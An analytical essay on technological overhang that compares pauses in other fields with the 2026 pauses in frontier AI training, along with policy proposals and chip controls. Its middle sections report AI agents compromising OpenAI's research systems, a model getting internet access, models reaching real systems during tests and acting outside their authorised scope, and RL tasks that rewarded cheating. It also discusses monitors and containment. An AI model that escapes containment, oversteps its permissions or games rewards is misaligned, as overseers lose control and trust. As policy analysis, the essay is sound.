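AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for cases of overhang, prompted by the worry that a pause in AI development would end in a sudden jump. It searched several hundred graphs from a database of 135 entries, most of them tracking a technology's cost and production, and from 21 case studies of technological records. To count as overhang, a technology had to show a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then fast growth back to the trend because of better inputs.

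AI Impacts found no good example, though the land speed record came closest. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't properly resume until 1963, when a car broke the record using a jet engine, which engineers had developed for military aircraft in the meantime. The record then rose extremely fast for two years, but never quite reached the old trend before stalling again. Few people were trying to break it, since even the most expensive cars cost only tens of millions of dollars.

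The capacity of optical cables followed the expected pattern more closely, but the pause had a technical cause, because engineers had to make three changes at once before the next generation of cables would work. AI Impacts also considered America's ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, because brewing and distilling continued abroad and industrial methods improved. It couldn't find comparable cost figures, but Americans drank less after the ban than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

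The several hundred graphs are weaker evidence against overhang than their number might suggest, because only technologies that were paused by outside forces can test for it, and AI Impacts does not say how many of those there were. If there were ten and none showed overhang, the true rate of overhang could still be as high as 26 percent.

Its explanations are plausible, though more speculative. Bans rarely end completely, so a field seldom gets the clean restart that overhang requires. AI Impacts cites a study by Zach Freitas-Groff of policies that narrowly won or lost state referendums. The chance that such a policy is still in effect falls to about 40 percent over a few decades and then levels off. Investors may also lose interest during a ban, and skilled people return more slowly than money does. Suppliers have less reason to improve an input when a big customer disappears, which lowers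 *k*.

Overhang is most likely when a field depends heavily on something that other industries keep buying and improving. One reader replied to AI Impacts that the speed of progress in most fields depends on research into the technology itself, whereas in AI it may depend on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

### When a new need appears

Customers may return to a stalled technology because the alternatives get worse. Wholesale gas in Europe cost around €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021. In August 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine and cut its gas deliveries, the price briefly passed €300. Existing nuclear reactors became much more valuable, including those that governments had promised to close.

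Belgium passed a law in 2003 to close all seven of its reactors and forbid new ones. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the government began talks with the reactors' owner, Engie, and agreed to keep the two youngest running until 2035. Parliament repealed the phase-out law by a large majority in May 2025 (World Nuclear News, *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended*, 2026). The other five reactors still closed between 2022 and 2025, two of them after the repeal.

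The Belgian government now wants to buy all seven reactors from Engie, but the two sides missed target dates in October and November 2026. They still disagreed about the price and set a new deadline of 12 December. The Brussels Times' *Belgian government and Engie miss second deadline for nuclear reactor takeover deal* notes that only two or possibly three reactors may be eligible for longer lives. The two still running have a guaranteed price of just over €90 per megawatt-hour, while market prices averaged €174 in October. So far the change of policy has kept open reactors running but hasn't restarted any closed ones.

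In the United States, the new customers for nuclear power are mostly technology companies. Data centres used about 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023, and the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected a share of 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. The Tom's Hardware article *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* explains that the reactors had closed because they cost too much to run. Data-centre operators, however, will pay extra for power they can get soon.

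The table separates these restarts from projects to increase the output of reactors that never closed. It is current as of the end of November 2026.

| Project | Added capacity | Buyer or backer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart of Palisades, Michigan | 805 MW | Two rural power cooperatives | Fuel loaded, no power yet |
| Restart of Three Mile Island Unit 1, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | Microsoft | Due in 2027 |
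| Restart of Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | Google | Due in 2029 |
| Upgrades to 11 Constellation reactors | 890 MW | Google | Due 2028–32 |
| Upgrade of Calvert Cliffs, Maryland | 190 MW | Amazon | Due 2030–32 |
| Upgrades to three Vistra plants | 433 MW | Federal loan offer | Loan not yet funded |

Together these projects would add about 3.8 gigawatts, or roughly 4 percent of US nuclear capacity, but none had delivered power. The figures for the Google and Vistra upgrades come from The Vanguard USA's *Google backs 890 MW nuclear uprates, DOE offers Vistra $4.2B*, and Constellation announced the Amazon deal. Google also agreed to buy 2.7 gigawatts from reactors that Constellation already runs, but that purchase adds nothing to the supply.

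Palisades is the furthest along. Its previous owner closed it in May 2022 and sold it to Holtec, which planned to dismantle it. Holtec decided to restart it instead, with the help of up to $1.52 billion in federal loan guarantees, according to WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026). Despite the Tom's Hardware headline, all of the plant's output will go to two rural cooperatives, according to WMUK's *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* (2026).

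Holtec originally planned to generate power at the Palisades nuclear plant in the autumn of 2025. Inspectors then found cracks in about 1,400 steam generator tubes. A later target of February 2026 also passed, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Palisades* (2026). In September 2026 a fuel assembly tipped over inside the reactor, according to Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026). Holtec needed a specially built machine to retrieve it. In October the energy secretary said the plant might restart by the end of November.

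On 30 November the Palisades reactor was in cold shutdown, with all its fuel loaded and its coolant below 93°C. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) lists the remaining steps, including safety tests, starting the nuclear reaction and connecting to the grid. Holtec's contract requires it to sell power by 1 March 2027. The plant needed all this work after only four years out of service, even though it had kept most of its equipment.

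Three Mile Island Unit 1, next to the reactor that melted down in 1979, ran until 2019, when it closed for commercial reasons. Its owner, Constellation, has renamed it the Crane Clean Energy Center and plans to restart it. In June 2026 regulators let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of grid rights to it from another plant (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026). The NRC finished its environmental review of the restart in September (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). Constellation has a twenty-year contract with Microsoft, so it can justify repairs that it couldn't have justified in 2019.

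Demand could still fall short of forecasts. Tom's Hardware warns that state forecasts include data centres that may never be built, and American utilities cancelled dozens of reactors in the 1970s and 1980s after trusting forecasts of rapid growth. Long contracts partly protect the restarts and upgrades, but a new reactor is riskier because it might not open until the 2030s.

The world's reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Fresh record set for nuclear generation in 2025* (2026). But only four new reactors joined the grid that year, and seven closed. Hangül (2026), in *Elektrikte yenilenebilir üretim küreselde nükleeri geçti*, puts nuclear power's share of the world's electricity at 8.8 percent, the lowest in 45 years. Output outside China fell slightly.

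More than twenty countries pledged in 2023 to triple nuclear capacity by 2050. *The state of nuclear power in 2026* (Quiggin, 2026) counts only one final investment decision as a result, for two reactors at Sizewell C in England that will open in the late 2030s at the earliest. Chinese or Russian companies were behind 51 of the 52 reactors begun between 2020 and 2025, according to World Nuclear Industry Status Report figures summarised by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. The exception was in South Korea, where suppliers had kept working through the change of policy.

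## The frontier AI pauses of 2026 and how each ended

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time and the work of training it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of its leading developers, and they paused parts of that work several times in 2026. The pauses that have ended lasted days or weeks, so the companies still had the people and computers they needed to restart.

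The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had called for a pause earlier, in March 2023. Its open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but most had no power over the firms that would have had to stop, and no leading laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk also signed, then launched his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

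Anthropic controlled its own training and had pledged to pause if its models outgrew its ability to control them. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the policy that contained the pledge, Anthropic had always been free to revise its commitments, and it had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar ones. Yet by August the company had paused some training without the pledge, so the pledge was a poor predictor of what it would do.

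### What the companies paused

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict huge amounts of text, and in reinforcement learning (RL), it practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. A company can pause one stage and continue the other.

The table relies mainly on the companies' own accounts: OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), *Path to Astra* (2026), and *Securing our frontier model training environment*; Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026); and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

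| What stopped | Trigger | Length | Exit condition | What continued | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL on models meant for release | A security incident in July, and signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model | Two weeks | Safer research systems and wider monitoring | Some other research, under stricter controls | OpenAI finished the first round of changes |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | The same | At least 10 days, until 28 August | More evidence that models behave as intended | Smaller training runs and tests | New safety and security requirements |
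| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days, until 1 October | Stronger containment | Security testing | Repairs and a ban on internet access |
| Anthropic: cyber tests of unreleased models | Models reached real computer systems during tests | Brief for internal tests; over by 31 August for external ones | Better isolation and monitoring | Other work on the models | New safeguards and rules for outside testers |
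| Anthropic: higher-risk RL | The same | Several weeks; partly still paused on 31 August | A working monitor, or a manual review | Lower-risk RL | The new monitor, for most of the work |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks, from November | Anthropic's satisfaction with security and alignment | Existing products and safety work | Not yet over in early December |

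OpenAI's summer restrictions began on 20 July, when it shut down a service used for training after finding that AI agents had compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, ten days after its announcement of 18 August, but gave no start date for the hold on that run. If the hold began with the shutdown, it lasted 39 days. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

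The length of the September pause is clearer. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it restarted on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, which puts the start at 20 September. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so counting from the start to the announcement would wrongly give 33 days.

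Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found several weaknesses during an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume.

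Anthropic also stopped some work that summer, as Axios confirmed in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). According to the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic's RL pause was more important than its pause in testing, but smaller than OpenAI's two-week pause.

Anthropic had already frozen changes to its RL tasks for about a month in April. Its reviewers could not keep up with new tasks, some of which rewarded models for cheating. During the freeze they flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set criteria for each team to meet before going back. Most teams had met them by early summer. Anthropic described these measures in the post of 31 August, four months after the freeze began,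 so a list of pauses compiled in July would probably have missed the freeze.

### After the restart

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By late November OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to the AI newsletter TheZvi. The Chinese business news site Yicai also lists the launch of GPT-6 Cyber on 6 November in *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). Cancelling one model therefore did little to slow the company's releases, although customers might otherwise have had a comparable model sooner.

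Google kept releasing models throughout the autumn. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the last called Gemini 4 Neon, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says Neon ranks first on a coding index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. Early users quoted by TheZvi were impressed, and one said Neon had solved problems no other model could.

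Anthropic kept releasing models too. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, reports that it launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The company has since put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it is better at detecting misuse. Postponing pre-training in November affects a model that was still some time from release, so it may not reduce sales for months.

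Even if Anthropic stopped completely for six weeks, it would still be moving quickly. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, which reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, 46 weeks of work would produce about 1.8 times as much progress as the whole previous year. Anthropic would have made less progress than it could have, but an outsider who looked only at its new models might not notice a slowdown.

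### Proposals to slow the whole field

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, including ways to check that it was happening, but they did not yet ask any company to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

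According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the problem behind the letter is that the companies might all be safer if they slowed down together, but one that slows alone risks losing its position. This risk is the same *L* that made driverless taxi companies reluctant to wait. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped word the July statement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later gave the opposing view, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

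In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his three steps: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, democratic governments and the industry would regulate the pace together, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

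In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposes a law with risk assessments before training, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that helps to build its successor, and a general way to control the pace of AI development. To control the pace, he would let regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he doesn't propose values for those thresholds. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

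The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop later ones, except for safety work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

Suppose only the newest model can build the next one, which takes *g* days, and each new model must first wait *w* days. The number of generations in a year is then

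365 / (*g* + *w*)

| Days to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 73.0 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

A 14-day wait makes little difference while each generation takes months. A 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, however fast the models become. The effect would be weaker in practice, because staff could keep working with the previous model during the wait. The company also has to decide which work counts as safety research, and it has an interest in defining it broadly.

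Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement on 30 November. They proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising that limit as safety methods improved. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before its models crossed each new capability threshold. Unlike a waiting period, the limit would have no expiry date, so slow progress on safety could keep it in place for years.

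OpenAI has also suggested that companies publish the perplexity of their pre-trained models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as a guide to the pace of progress. Outsiders could use the figures to see whether pre-training had slowed. But the figures probably would not have shown most of the 2026 pauses, which affected reinforcement learning and testing.

### Who gains from a pause

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's second essay, after the largest initial public offering on record. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It also notes that Anthropic had already told investors in a filing on 26 October that it was delaying pre-training by more than a month.

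That filing weakens the charge that the delay is only publicity. Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. False statements in such a document carry legal penalties, so the blog's author accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. The 15.9 percent rise in the share price on the day of the essay doesn't settle the matter, because funds that track MSCI's stock indexes had to buy the shares that day.

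Critics also suspect that leading companies want rules to protect their lead. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues against rules aimed only at leading laboratories with large legal teams because those laboratories would end up writing the rules and shutting others out. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits.

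This argument explains the companies' support for a law better than it explains their own pauses. A leader stays ahead if everyone has to slow down equally, but lets its rivals catch up if it pauses alone. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months and stopped completely for six weeks, it would lose half its lead. In practice it would lose less, because other research would continue and it might recover some of the delay through overhang.

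The companies answer that their caution has hurt their business. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, TheZvi partly agrees, but adds that at other times Anthropic has not done the right thing, or had little choice.

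Both companies also say they want binding rules. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei's proposal would let regulators block a company's internal training as well as its commercial releases, which would restrict Anthropic too. The embedded evaluators he proposes could also check the dates that outsiders can't see now. Bores's complaint about lobbying suggests that a fair test is whether the companies support such a bill once its details start to hurt their interests.

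### Forecasting from pauses this short

The pauses that ended had exit conditions that engineers could meet by repairing systems and adding monitors. The companies controlled that work and had strong reasons to finish it quickly. These pauses are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the exit condition were something nobody yet knows how to do, such as proving that a far more capable model will behave as intended. Such a pause might last much longer, or the company might lower its standard. Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, yet OpenAI restarted training on 1 October.

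The cases are also few and closely related. Most involve two companies reacting to similar incidents in one summer, and Anthropic began its investigation because of OpenAI's disclosure, so counting them as six independent observations would greatly overstate the evidence. They also provide little evidence about whether government restrictions on AI would last longer. The government restriction that Nolan describes did not, as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls.

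OpenAI stopped again, for a related reason, 23 days after restarting its largest run. A wider pause also followed the influenza researchers' pause. When a company fixes the flaw that caused a pause but its models keep getting better at finding other flaws, the chance of another pause may matter more than the length of the first.

Some restrictions remained after training resumed. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model use it monitored. If total computing power is fixed, about 83 percent of it (1/1.2) remains for the models themselves. This overhead varies by task and may fall with better methods, but it could eventually slow research more than the pauses did.

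Anthropic's current delay will be more informative if its safety work isn't finished by January. Google has a strong new model on sale, shareholders can now watch Anthropic's share price every day, and Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied. An extension under those conditions would be better evidence of lasting restraint than any of the pauses that ended on time.

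## Which of these conditions frontier AI shares

AI companies ended most of their 2026 pauses by repairing their own systems, so those pauses are a poor guide to a restriction meant to last for years. The conditions that prolonged or shortened slowdowns in other fields are a better guide. The table applies them to a hypothetical ban by the major governments on training AI models more capable than today's. "Favours fading" means a condition would tend to end the ban early, and "favours lasting" means it would help keep the ban in force.

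| Question | Frontier AI | Answer | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had money and customers already gone? | No | Favours fading | Recombinant DNA |
| Who keeps the value? | Developers can charge for much of it | Favours fading | Driverless taxis |
| Are there workarounds? | Better algorithms and open models | Favours fading | Britain's ban on exporting machinery |
| How many developers must comply? | A handful now, probably more later | Unclear | Heritable genome editing |
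| How many chip makers must comply? | Very few | Favours lasting | Uranium enrichment |
| Do governments want it for security? | Yes, in both leading countries | Favours fading | Hydrogen bomb, 1950 |
| Is the objection about risk or morals? | Mainly risk, but nobody agrees what would prove safety | Unclear | Enhanced viruses |
| Are existing rules hard to remove? | Few bind training at all | Favours fading | The 2012 bird flu pause |
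| Who is better organised? | The companies, except in some local disputes | Favours fading | Cars in Britain, 1896 |
| Will public alarm last? | People were worried before the 2026 incidents | Unclear | Three Mile Island |
| Would skills decay? | Slowly | Favours fading | Cloud seeding |

Seven of the eleven answers favour fading, but one strong condition can outweigh several weak ones. For example, a voting rule helped the whaling moratorium survive decades of open defiance. For AI, the strongest condition favouring persistence is that few companies can make the chips.

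### Money and customers

In 2023, AI Impacts estimated annual funding for AI at around $100 billion, and Microsoft had recently invested $10 billion in OpenAI. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. That is up to $125 billion a year for one project, more than the estimate for the whole field two years earlier. Companies don't always spend what they announce, but investors have also put in their own money, including in Anthropic's record share sale.

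Korzekwa expected AI's value to be easier to capture than the value of nuclear power or geoengineering, but he wasn't sure how it compared with drug development. Developers charge for subscriptions and for each use of a model, as Waymo charges for rides. They also risk losing *L*, the value of their position, if a rival trains a better model while they wait.

A limit on training alone would cost less than a ban on AI because companies could keep selling the models they already have. But investors have paid for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving, so they would have a strong reason to lobby for an early end to the limit.

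### Ways around a limit on training

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing power. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If it falls by a factor of *e* a year, work that needs *N* chips today will need only *M* chips after

log(*N*/*M*) / log(*e*)

years. Barnett says training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. The table starts from the larger number.

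| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Years until 1,000 chips are enough | Years until 100 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 1.7 |

A government that banned large training runs would therefore have to keep lowering the limit and eventually monitor small computer rooms. The estimates vary too widely to tell whether reaching that point would take two years or six. Barnett thinks governments would also have to restrict some AI research for restraint to last more than a few months.

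A long restriction would probably slow improvements in algorithms, because researchers test new ideas by training models and could no longer train the largest ones. Heninger also expects money and talent to move to other industries. The figures above are therefore closer to a worst case for a restriction that people mostly obey.

Open models offer another way around a slowdown. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough chips can run a copy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind the best models of any kind. It also estimated that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of about seven months since 2023.

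If a restriction bound only American companies, Chinese developers might catch up in well under a year. They could take longer if they rely on copying American methods, since there would be nothing new to copy. China's government wants open models to spread. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), President Xi has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of large developing countries.

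Britain couldn't stop Samuel Slater from carrying its textile methods to America in his head. A published model is even easier to move. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

### Chips and large data centres

Making the chips is much harder than copying a model. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. Three companies supply nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need. Barnett points out that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, so a holdout could not quickly build its own supply.

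Governments could use this concentration to enforce a limit by counting chips as they leave the factory, allowing sales only to approved data centres, and monitoring how those centres use them. Most of the world's AI computing power is already in relatively few large data centres, which use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Governments can monitor uranium enrichment in a similar way, by watching a few suppliers of specialised parts instead of everyone who understands the physics.

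The comparison is weaker for chips that companies have already sold. If there were 20 million AI chips in the world and inspectors found 99 percent of them, the missing 200,000 would be enough for two of the largest training runs in Barnett's range. Some chips have been smuggled across borders, and others may be in military sites that no government wants to open to inspectors. Developers are also learning to spread one training run across several small sites.

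Export controls help keep the supply of advanced chips concentrated, but they may also end that concentration by pushing China to make its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the most advanced chip China may buy is Nvidia's H200, which is in the company's second tier. Treasury Secretary Bessent said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, a future agreement would have to cover two supply chains, and American export controls would give Washington little influence over China's.

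### Barnett's fifteen routes to losing control

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided they had to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a halt to the most dangerous AI development. His plan would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, though he defers to an earlier proposal for the exact limit. Countries would move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that weakened the limit, and inspect one another. People could keep using existing models.

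He would limit training because it is easier to police than the use of trained models. A model that took 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. He would therefore stop companies from training any model that could cause a catastrophe, help build another model that could, or be modified to do either.

Barnett then lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the option of restraint, and judges how easily they could reverse each one.

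| Area | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cheating on chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones | – |
| Training limit | – | Training across many small sites; failed limits on research | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI |
| Dangerous models | – | – | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can run without people |
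| Politics | Company influence; countries refusing inspections; weak enforcement | Dependence on AI and public support for it; changes in world politics | – |

Four routes are reversible, six are difficult to reverse and five are almost impossible to reverse. Most of the political obstacles are in the first two columns, which seems encouraging because a later government could curb company lobbying or agree to inspections.

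But a reversible obstacle can do lasting damage before it is reversed. Barnett thinks eight of the fifteen routes could lead directly to someone training a dangerous model, and he calls two of those eight reversible: cheating on chip monitoring and refusing inspections. If a country refused inspectors for five years and then accepted them, any dangerous model trained in those years would still exist.

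Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, because no one knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Developers make many copies during ordinary training, and an employee could keep another. South Africa could show that it had dismantled its bombs partly because inspectors could account for the uranium, but a deleted model leaves no comparable material to measure.

Barnett's ratings are judgements, and he doesn't estimate how likely each route is. He admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before a model is trained what it will be able to do. He therefore concludes that governments should act early by tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them. This is reasonable if the costs are as small as he expects, though governments would still have to persuade chip buyers and foreign rivals to accept the monitoring.

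### Rivalry and talks between the United States and China

The US government wants to keep its lead in AI for security reasons. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran.

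The US and Chinese governments are talking, but mostly about avoiding accidents. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November Bessent said the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

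When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, the incident channel looked less certain. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports only an agreement in principle to explore one, and says that what it would cover and how it would work were still unclear. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement.

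None of these agreements limits how capable either country's models may become. They resemble the hotline that the US and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, which was meant to prevent misunderstandings and did not reduce either side's weapons. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US announced new measures to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. China threatened countermeasures the next day.

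The talks so far do little to reduce *r*, the probability that a rival goes ahead, or *D*, the damage if it does. An agreement on training would need inspections, but a data centre training a model can be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their distrust. Those treaties came decades into the arms race, though, when both sides had more than enough weapons.

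American officials cite China's progress as a reason not to pause, but if Chinese chip makers are many years behind, the United States may have time to slow down and restart before it loses its lead. York made a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. Chinese models have been much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips, though, so the United States probably has less time than its lead in chips suggests.

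### What opponents want

Most of the AI researchers asking for a way to slow down are worried about risk, and many of them would want the slowdown to end. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi reports that Dean Ball, who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI, said most signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. These people would probably support lifting a restriction once they thought the danger was under control.

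They may find it hard to agree when that is. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, said he would use the extra time for independent audits, better ways to understand what happens inside models, and stronger defences against biological attacks. All of these could reduce the risk, but none has an obvious end point. The dispute over enhanced viruses has lasted fourteen years partly because a good safety record could not rule out a rare disaster.

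Other opponents object to AI replacing human work, or to companies training models on writers' work without permission. Proof that a model is safe would not satisfy them. If they joined the people worried about catastrophe, a restriction might outlast the original fear, as happened with whaling. But the two groups might want different rules, since a limit on training future models would not stop companies from replacing workers with today's models.

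Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further than the letter and asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development now. He quoted their earlier promises to stop if their models became too dangerous to control, and said senators would act if the companies didn't. His argument about risk would be easier to answer if the companies had stated in advance exactly what would make them stop and restart.

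### Laws, lobbying and opinion

AI laws are tightening in some places and being delayed in others. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In December 2025 Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws in court. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but three months later the European Commission proposed a delay of up to sixteen months to its rules on high-risk uses such as hiring.

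The delayed European rules would not have stopped anyone from training a more powerful model, and neither would California's. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted by thezvi, says no US law explicitly forbids a company from letting AI systems improve themselves indefinitely. So even if rules are hard to repeal once adopted, there are few limits on AI development to keep in place. Reporting rules could still matter later, because an agency that already collects information about incidents can more easily add requirements after a serious one.

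Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might also break competition law. Hammond suggests using a section of the Defense Production Act of 1950 to allow shared safety tests and coordinated delays. The section protects some government-approved agreements between companies from antitrust suits. Such an arrangement could start quickly, but a later government could also end it quickly.

The companies are well organised and have a lot of money. In August 2025 a political group called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Its backers included Greg Brockman, who has since co-written OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Barnett also cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site aimed at discrediting critics.

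Opponents have done better locally. Data Center Watch, a project that follows these disputes, counted $64 billion of American data-centre projects blocked or delayed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. People who live near a planned data centre have a clear reason to organise because they expect noise and higher electricity bills. But a company can often build somewhere else, so a local victory may change where a model is trained more than whether it is.

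Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, worry that public pressure could produce a badly designed law. Their example is a recent proposal to ban AI data centres, which would also stop people from using the chips for medicine and other research. They would rather limit the most dangerous kinds of automated AI research and move people and chips to other work. This narrower rule would probably last longer, because fewer businesses would have a reason to fight it.

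Americans were uneasy about AI before the incidents of 2026. In a Pew Research Center poll in June 2025, 50 percent were more concerned than excited about its growing use, up from 37 percent in 2021. In a Gallup poll that spring, 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. This concern didn't depend on one accident, so it may fade less than the alarm after a disaster usually does. But the pollsters didn't ask people what they would give up, and respondents may care more about AI once a restriction affects a service they use.

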